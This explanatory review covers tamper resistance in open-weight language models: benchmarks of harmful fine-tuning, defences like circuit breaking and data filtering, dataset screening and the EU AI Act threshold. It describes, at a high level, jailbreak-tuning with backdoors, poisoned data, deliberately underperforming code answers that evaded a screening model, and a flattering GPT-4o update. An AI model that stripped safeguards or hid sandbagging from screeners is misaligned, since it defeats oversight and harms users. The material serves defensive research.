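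Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such tests comparable, and used it on 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

Two of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one with LoRA and one without, to represent accidents. Six used harmful data, and the ninth altered the model's internal numbers while it ran, without changing its weights. A program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering, or 7,560 attempts in all. For each pairing, the team kept the highest StrongREJECT score among the attempts that stayed within the 10% limit.

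Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Since any refusal scores zero, these models must have rarely refused and mostly given specific, convincing answers.

The table shows the average score across models for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with the prompt tricks people use to get past refusals.

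| Kind of tampering | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 |

The first method produced the worst score for 14 of the 21 models, but an attacker using any of the others would have done nearly as well. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 afterward, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

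Tampering doesn't always account for most of a high final score. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering. The score also reflects both how willing a model is to comply and how competent its answers are, which complicates comparisons between chat models and their base versions. After tampering, the Llama chat models tended to score higher than the base models, apparently because they wrote better answers, since refusal rates were similar. In the Qwen family, the chat models ended up slightly safer, so ordinary alignment training gave no consistent protection.

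The team also ran smaller searches on two larger models. With 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. These results show no sign that size helps, though both larger models are still small compared with the largest open-weight models.

TamperBench leaves out some of the ways a small dataset can affect a model. Its nine kinds of tampering do not include pruning, quantization or merging, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have yet to test tamper-resistant training against these. A worst-case score also doesn't show how quickly the safeguard failed.

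### Measuring the whole run

Two models can reach the same bad result after very different amounts of training. To capture the difference, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned models on biology text for 500 updates and tested them every 100 updates. Their safety score is the share of questions that the model gets wrong on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Their capability score is its average accuracy on three general tests. The "tamper resistance integral" combines the two over the run:

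integral = (1 / T) ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Here t is the number of updates so far and T is the total. (The published formula omits the division by T, but the published scores, all below 1, imply it.)

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-update run, and the safety of each drops from 0.75 to 0.35, after 400 updates for the first model and after 50 for the second. Both would score the same on a test at the end of the run, but their integrals would differ. The first model's integral is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35) = 0.40, and the second's is 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 0.23.

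Multiplying the two scores at each point also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another. Of the 11 models they tested, a Llama 3 8B with TAR, a defence that simulates tampering during training, came last with an integral of 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a safety of about 0.75, so this model must often have failed to give a valid answer.

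The integral doesn't distinguish a safeguard from ordinary ignorance. Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.334 and the larger Qwen3 4B only 0.284, although neither had a special defence. The smaller model may have known less biology. Small differences in the ranking also mean little, because each test had only 100 questions. The best defended Llama scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Changing the batch size alone moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

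TamperBench searches for the worst outcome, while TamperTest tracks the decline under a fixed attack that may be far from the worst. A developer could combine the two benchmarks by publishing the whole curve for the strongest attack that TamperBench's search found.

### Defences added after pretraining

Some defences, including TAR, train the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Developers make a temporary copy of the model, fine-tune it on harmful data and measure how unsafe it has become. They then adjust the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would do less damage. They repeat these steps many times, mixing in ordinary training to preserve the model's abilities.

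Other safeguards are meant to disrupt how the model processes harmful material internally. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model on harmless and harmful text together. The training aims to keep the activations for harmless text unchanged, while moving those for harmful text at right angles to the original activations (a cosine similarity of zero) so that later layers can no longer use them. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations in ways that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

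Neither approach did well in TamperBench. A refinement of circuit breaking reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it may help against accidental loss of safeguards. After malicious tampering, the average was 0.85 with or without it. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

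The defences' inventors had released these versions. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, using the inventors' recommended settings. None of these defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

A likely reason is that these defences leave most of the dangerous knowledge in the weights and only make it harder to reach. Further fine-tuning then has to undo a fairly small change, much as it does with refusals.

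### Claims of thousands, findings of hundreds

Papers that introduce defences commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, according to Casper and colleagues. But when other researchers tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred updates. Ordinary safety training and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, failed within dozens of updates.

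Part of this gap may come from counting examples in one case and updates in the other. With 16 examples per update, 5,000 examples make only about 310 updates, so a claim of "thousands of examples" and a finding of "several hundred updates" could describe the same defence. But 50,000 examples would make more than 3,000 updates, so the difference in units can't explain the larger claims.

The rest probably comes from weaker attacks. A team that invents a defence also chooses the attacks used to test it, and a defence tuned to one set of attacks may fail against another. Booster's results show how much a defence's performance can vary between attacks. The best remedy is to have someone else look for attacks that break the defence, with the freedom to change the data, the settings and the training method.

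Casper and colleagues estimate that a training run of several thousand updates may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so needing that many updates is not much of an obstacle. A defence has more practical value if it forces the attacker to obtain data that is expensive or hard to find.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to build safeguards that survive further training by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed biology text that could be relevant to weapons.

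A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. A milder version used a small classifier to readmit harmless documents in the last stage of training. The classifier needed less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests outside biology.

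The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 updates and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the team's versions of circuit breaking withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly defeated circuit breaking but didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models.

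The researchers concede that 10,000 updates is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 updates could probably run thousands. They think the data is the more serious obstacle. Their attack trained the model twice on 24,453 specialised documents from a research collection that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to build. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

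Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When the team put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The practical harm may be limited, since someone who can find the right paper can also read it, but a model that searches and combines many papers could still save a non-expert a lot of work.

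Other experiments suggest a smaller advantage for filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, then measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore normal performance on medical text. At the largest size, a model whose data was filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as an unlearned model, while one whose data was filtered by token needed 13 times as much. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, but the protection from unlearning weakened faster than the protection from filtering as models grew.

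Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models learn slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a change to some of the attention weights that leaves a model's outputs the same but alters how it responds to training. For example, a network that multiplies two weights outputs 6 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 0.02 and 300, but adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the output to 6.3 in the first case and to 36 in the second. After a change of this kind, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model became slower to fine-tune than the strictly filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it.

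This result covers particular runs and a limited budget, and it doesn't show that the filtered models contain hidden knowledge. Before any attack, they scored near chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. But slow learning alone is weak evidence that knowledge is missing. A tester should also try training methods that would cancel out a change in the weights that slows learning.

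### Why filtering protects knowledge better than refusals

The same approach has been much less effective for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. Two earlier studies found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate through prompts, perhaps because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

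The team's explanation is that knowledge and tendencies depend on training data differently. Technical knowledge consists of many precise facts, found in a small share of documents. If a developer removes those documents, an attacker has to teach the model those facts. A model needs no such facts to comply with a request. It learns to follow instructions from all kinds of harmless text, so a few examples can be enough to extend that habit to harmful requests.

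The amounts of data fit this explanation. Sixty-four examples brought Llama 3 70B Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93, while two passes through more than 24,000 documents did not fully restore the missing biology knowledge in a much smaller model. The first experiment measured compliance and the second measured factual accuracy, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap in data.

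The distinction between knowledge and tendencies only partly predicts which safeguards last. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on entire fields of science or engineering, and they cite work in which it failed to protect against narrower topics. A model trained on much of a field may be able to infer a small missing part, or learn it quickly from a few examples.

Filtering therefore limits what a model can do after it loses its refusals, but doesn't prevent that loss. A model with no knowledge of dangerous biology could still learn from a small dataset to write abuse, help with fraud or give reckless personal advice. Neither TamperBench nor TamperTest tested for reckless personal advice.

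### Partial filtering in gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two commercial releases show that filtering achieves much less when developers remove only part of the relevant data. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology text out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model family of August 2025, and roughly halved several other biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After training both to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have had little effect.

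This is good evidence against partial filtering but weak evidence against thorough filtering. Half of a very large biology collection may still contain most of the important facts several times over, whereas the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed every document its keyword search flagged. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores.

Further training reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while largely preserving its general performance. Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, imagining an attacker with millions of dollars for computing and access to expert data. The result was still weaker overall than o3, another OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged this version to be below the "High"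 capability threshold in biology and cybersecurity. The release looked acceptable almost entirely because the model's abilities were limited, rather than because of its refusals.

Cybersecurity is a harder case for filtering because the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and defend it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

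The cuts therefore prevented only 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, or about a sixth. One reason may be that they came late in training. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company removed security data from the middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning but kept the general coding tasks in both. K3.1 Pro still had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and more coding practice probably made that knowledge more useful.

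Moonshot's comparison also doesn't test tamper resistance, because Moonshot measured both versions without trying to restore the missing skill. A proper test would fine-tune the released model on security data and record how many examples and updates it takes to get back to 90.5%.

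## Checks for developers, fine-tuning providers and regulators

Anyone who adapts a model with a small dataset can run checks at five points: when they collect the data, before training, during training, before release and while people use the model. The order is the same for both kinds of calibration dataset, although there is less to screen in sample text used for compression. No single check catches everything, and several work only for a company that keeps control of the weights.

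### Recording where a small dataset came from

A good record lets someone else rebuild the altered model from the original and trace a fault to its source. For training data, it should state where every example came from, how many came from each source, how they were chosen, and whether a person or a model wrote them. The number from each source matters because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to corrupt a model, however much clean data there is. For compression, merging and steering, the engineer should keep the sample texts themselves, even if they were a tool's default, since a few hundred passages take up almost no storage.

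The record should also contain a cryptographic hash of the dataset and of the weights before and after fine-tuning. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file changes the code. Two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same file, but this doesn't tell them whether the file is safe.

Open-weight models need such records most because many people in different countries may modify and redistribute them. Casper and colleagues point out that these long supply chains make it easier for one participant to introduce a harmful behaviour and harder to work out who was responsible. Someone who downloads a model with no record of its training data should run every test.

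### Why reading the data is not enough

A small dataset is quick to read. At a minute per example, 300 examples take five hours, and a careful reader will catch the openly harmful ones. But harmless-looking examples can also weaken refusals, as the experiments on ordinary tasks showed, and subtle faults are easy to miss.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built ten datasets of 1,000 answers, each with one kind of fault, such as invented medical statistics or praise for bad business ideas. They kept an answer only if a monitoring model judged that a safety reviewer would not flag it. They then trained GPT-4.1 on all ten datasets through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the company's screening evidently didn't block them.

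The same team asked a model to find the bad examples in a mixed dataset. A quarter of the examples were coding answers in which the assistant deliberately did worse than it could. The model found only 2% of these, and a more neutral instruction raised the figure to 9%. Such answers are hard to find because one mediocre answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and the pattern shows only across many answers. Someone who knows how a screening method works can also write data to evade it.

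A comparison in the next experiment shows that a judge model can also fail on a larger scale. Newer tools therefore try to estimate how the data will change a model instead of judging how the text reads.

### Tracing damage through gradients

Gradient attribution looks for training examples that would push a model's weights in the same direction as harmful answers would. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made this practical for large datasets. For each example, the software computes gradients in only the last four blocks of the network and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. It then compares the result with the gradients for a collection of unsafe answers. Processing 939,343 examples took 61 minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in data centres.

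They tested the idea on the insecure-code dataset that causes emergent misalignment, using 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They measured success by AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible cut-off. It has a simple meaning here:

AUC = probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one

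A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table gives the results for two models, before and after training on the insecure code.

| Model used to compute the gradients | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

The AUC of 0.865 therefore applies to a model that was already misaligned, and the researchers compared the examples with harmful answers that this model had written. The method could help an investigator find the cause of a known fault. Developers would want a warning before training, but at that stage the method did no better than chance on Mistral and little better than chance on Qwen. The result also depends on which model wrote the harmful answers. When the researchers used Mistral's answers with the altered Qwen model, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the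 secure code usually got the higher score.

Even a detector with an AUC of 0.865 produces many false alarms when bad examples are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are bad, and the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the good examples would flag about 47 bad examples and 495 good ones.

In the million-example run, Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to score Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% of examples that most resembled unsafe answers. They then trained four other models on the rest. The table shows how often adversarial-suffix attacks succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

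| Model trained | Full dataset | Random fifth removed | Fifth removed by a judge model | Fifth removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Filtering by gradients worked better than filtering with a judge model that read the text, which barely helped the three smaller models. The filtered models kept about the same general ability but were still far from safe, and removing more data did not help. Removing 40% instead of 20% raised the rate for Llama 3.2 1B to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with the full dataset.

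A reviewer can also learn little from the examples that the filter removed, which included failed attempts to run Python code, simple word problems and even a plain refusal of an illegal request. Reddy and colleagues describe such patterns as only suggestive. A developer who uses the filter should check that it hasn't removed the examples that teach the model to refuse.

### Forecasting problems before training

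Chen and colleagues tried to predict whether a dataset would cause a particular problem, such as deception or flattery, before anyone trained a model on it. One model sampled 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and wrote a short report on any worrying patterns. Another model used the report to score how strongly the data would encourage each of 16 problems. A simple statistical formula then combined each score with how often the problem had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

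The researchers tested the method on 426 combinations of model, dataset and problem. They counted a problem as real if training significantly increased how often the model chose bad answers to multiple-choice questions, and by more than harmless training normally does. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.801. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of problems caught and the share of cases without a problem cleared, was 69.7%. Asking leading models directly worked much less well, with a balanced accuracy of 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 50% for guessing.

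Part of the method's success came from information about which problems are common. A version without access to the dataset still had an AUC of 0.736. Adding the data raised this to about 0.80, a useful but modest gain. The method also uses little information about the particular model, so it mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general.

A forecast requires a few calls to commercial models and no training run. But developing the formula behind it required results from 154 fine-tuning runs, one for each pairing of a model with a dataset. Those runs all trained models to imitate written answers, and the forecasts may not hold for reinforcement learning or for much larger datasets.

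The forecasts are less clearly useful for cleaning a dataset. The team used them to remove 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On multiple-choice questions, training on the full set increased a small Qwen model's misalignment by 2.05 percentage points, while training on the cleaned set increased it by 0.92. For GPT-4.1, the increases were 1.28 and 1.17 points, and removing 244 conversations at random led to a smaller increase of 0.73. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the cleaned data had no clear advantage over the full set. A forecast is therefore a better reason to test a model thoroughly than to delete particular examples.

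### Training and retesting

Before training, the developer should save the original weights and decide which test results would stop the release, because setting the limits afterwards makes it tempting to excuse a bad result. Saving several intermediate versions during training lets the developer see when a problem appeared and go back to an earlier version. LoRA is a sensible default for an ordinary task, but models trained with it need the same tests.

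The usual before-and-after tests have to use the exact model that people will get, after any compression or merging and with any steering vector and standing instructions in place. If any of these changes later, the model has to be tested again, even if the dataset is the same.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, offer another quick screen for developers with many versions to test. Their Refusal Alignment Score measures how closely a model's activations on harmful prompts match the refusal directions of the original model. It uses only 33 prompts (11 harmless, 11 harmful and 11 harmful ones worded to get past refusals), and the model doesn't have to write any answers. The score is

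RAS = 100 / (1 + e^(5(d − 0.75)))

where d is how far the match has dropped, scaled so that a badly damaged model in the same family typically has a d of about 1. A model with no drop scores 97.7, and one with a d of 1 scores 22.3.

Across 18 altered versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that failed. It ranked 127 of 153 pairs of models correctly by safety, so about one in six was wrong. Some individual scores were misleading. The original Gemma model scores 97.7 by definition because it is the reference, but it complied with 23.0% of harmful requests. One altered version matched its refusal direction less closely yet complied with only 7.6%. The quantized models that lost their refusals while the refusal direction hardly moved are another reason not to rely on such scores.

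The main advantage of scoring is speed. Scoring five Llama versions took 907 seconds including setup, while a test that generated and judged answers took 2,862 seconds. For five Gemma versions, scoring took 392 seconds and the test took almost nine hours. But for a single Llama version, the two methods took nearly the same time. The scoring times also exclude the manual choice of layers and the behavioural tests of other models needed for calibration. A company that alters only one model should therefore run the full test.

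### Checks that disappear once weights are public

A company that hosts fine-tuning sees the customer's data and runs the finished model on its own servers, so it can make every check a condition of service. It can inspect the data, test the model before the customer gets access, and keep filters on prompts and answers. It can also use the gradient and activation tools, which a customer can't use without access to the weights.

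Hosted models are also easier to correct after release than open-weight ones. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside testers then found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote.

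| Check | Company hosting fine-tuning | Developer after publishing weights | Person who downloads an altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the small dataset | Yes, for every job | No, unless the modifier shares it | Only if the modifier publishes it |
| Compare with the original model | Yes | Only for altered versions it can find | Yes, if the original is available |
| Filter prompts and answers | Yes | Can supply filters, but users can switch them off | Can add filters to their own copy |
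| Monitor use | Yes | No central view | Their own copy only |
| Withdraw a faulty version | Yes | Can stop distributing it, but copies remain | Can stop using their own copy |

A developer that plans to publish weights can keep some of these checks for a while by first offering limited access through its own service. Casper and colleagues recommend studying such staged releases because they let the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before releasing the weights.

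The host should actively look for problems as well as collect reports of harmful answers. It can rerun a fixed set of test prompts each week, read a sample of the model's ordinary advice (with suitable privacy protections), and look for unusual phrases that repeatedly come before bad answers, which could indicate a backdoor. If the customer adds data later, the new version should go through the whole sequence of checks again.

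### A release decision with numbers

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a customer-service model on 1,000 examples and worries that it now flatters customers who are wrong. In the tests of the forecasting method, about 22% of cases had a real problem, which will serve as the starting estimate. The method's balanced accuracy was about 70%. Assume that it catches 70% of faulty models and clears 70% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 similar models, the results would be:

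| Forecast | Faulty models | Sound models | Chance that a model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 154 | 234 | 40% |
| Cleared | 66 | 546 | 11% |

Most of the flagged models are sound. To decide what to do, the company also needs costs, which are invented here. Testing the finished model costs $2,000, rebuilding it with better data costs $20,000, and releasing a faulty model costs $100,000. The test catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly fails 2.5% of sound ones, and rebuilding always fixes the fault. The expected cost of testing is then

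$2,000 + $20,000 × P(test fails) + $100,000 × P(faulty but passes)

For a flagged model, this is $2,000 + $20,000 × 0.333 + $100,000 × 0.079, or about $16,600.

| Forecast | Release without testing | Rebuild without testing | Test, then release or rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | $39,700 | $20,000 | $16,600 |
| Cleared | $10,800 | $20,000 | $6,300 |

Testing is the cheapest choice for both flagged and cleared models. Rebuilding every flagged model without testing would waste about $12,100 per model on average, because 60% of them have nothing wrong. With the test, false alarms cost about $300 per flagged model. Skipping the test for cleared models would make sense only if the test cost more than about $6,500.

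The forecast becomes useful after the model passes its first test. A flagged model that passes still has a 12% chance of being faulty, compared with 2.4% for a cleared one. A second test with new prompts, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would save the company about $5,200 on average for a flagged model, after the cost of the test. For a cleared model, it would lose about $900 on average. The company should therefore release a cleared model after one pass, but test a flagged one twice.

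These conclusions depend on the invented costs. If a faulty release cost $1 million, as it might for a model that gives medical advice, rebuilding a flagged model immediately would be cheaper than relying on a single test. The 22% is also uncertain, because many of the datasets in that study contained deliberate faults. A company with careful suppliers would probably start from a lower figure, so an even larger share of its alarms would be false.

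### The European threshold for modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider too only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

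If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. A modifier above the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data, but has extra duties if the original model posed systemic risk.

This is still the rule. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

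Fine-tuning on a small dataset uses far less computation than the threshold. For full fine-tuning, computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, so for a given model, token counts are enough for comparison. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. Ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, come to 25,000 tokens. That is 1/200,000,000 of the threshold, yet ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Even the training runs on Tulu 3 used at most about 600 million tokens, or roughly 1/8,300 of the threshold.

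There are still good reasons for a compute threshold. A regulator can check it from training records without settling disputes about judges and test prompts. It also exempts the many people who adapt models for ordinary tasks, which the Commission considers important for innovation. The limit is relative to the original training compute, so the same rule works for small and large models. The duties also suit large modifications better. Ten examples add little knowledge to a model and raise few copyright questions, so most of the original documentation remains accurate.

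Computation is a weak test because it measures the amount of training rather than its effect on the model. Removing a model's refusals could increase its systemic risk, one of the Commission's own criteria, with almost no computation. The duty to document new training data also begins only above the threshold, so the law does not require most people who use small datasets to document them.

The guidelines leave some room for judgement, since they describe the threshold as "indicative", and the law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that they call for case-by-case assessment. The FAQ leaves less room, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. A modifier who stays below that limit can reasonably expect the Commission not to treat them as a provider.

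Other parts of the Act can still apply. Rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, take effect in December 2027 and depend on what a system is for, not on how much computation went into modifying it. The Commission says that control of the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service. The company might therefore remain responsible for the altered model.

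The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who should take on a provider's full duties, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's values have changed. A lighter rule could require anyone who distributes a modified model commercially to publish a record of the data used and the results of safety tests run before and after the change. This would take far less work than full documentation and would catch many accidents. It would do little to stop people who remove safeguards on purpose and upload the result anonymously, so the sites that host such models would have to enforce it.
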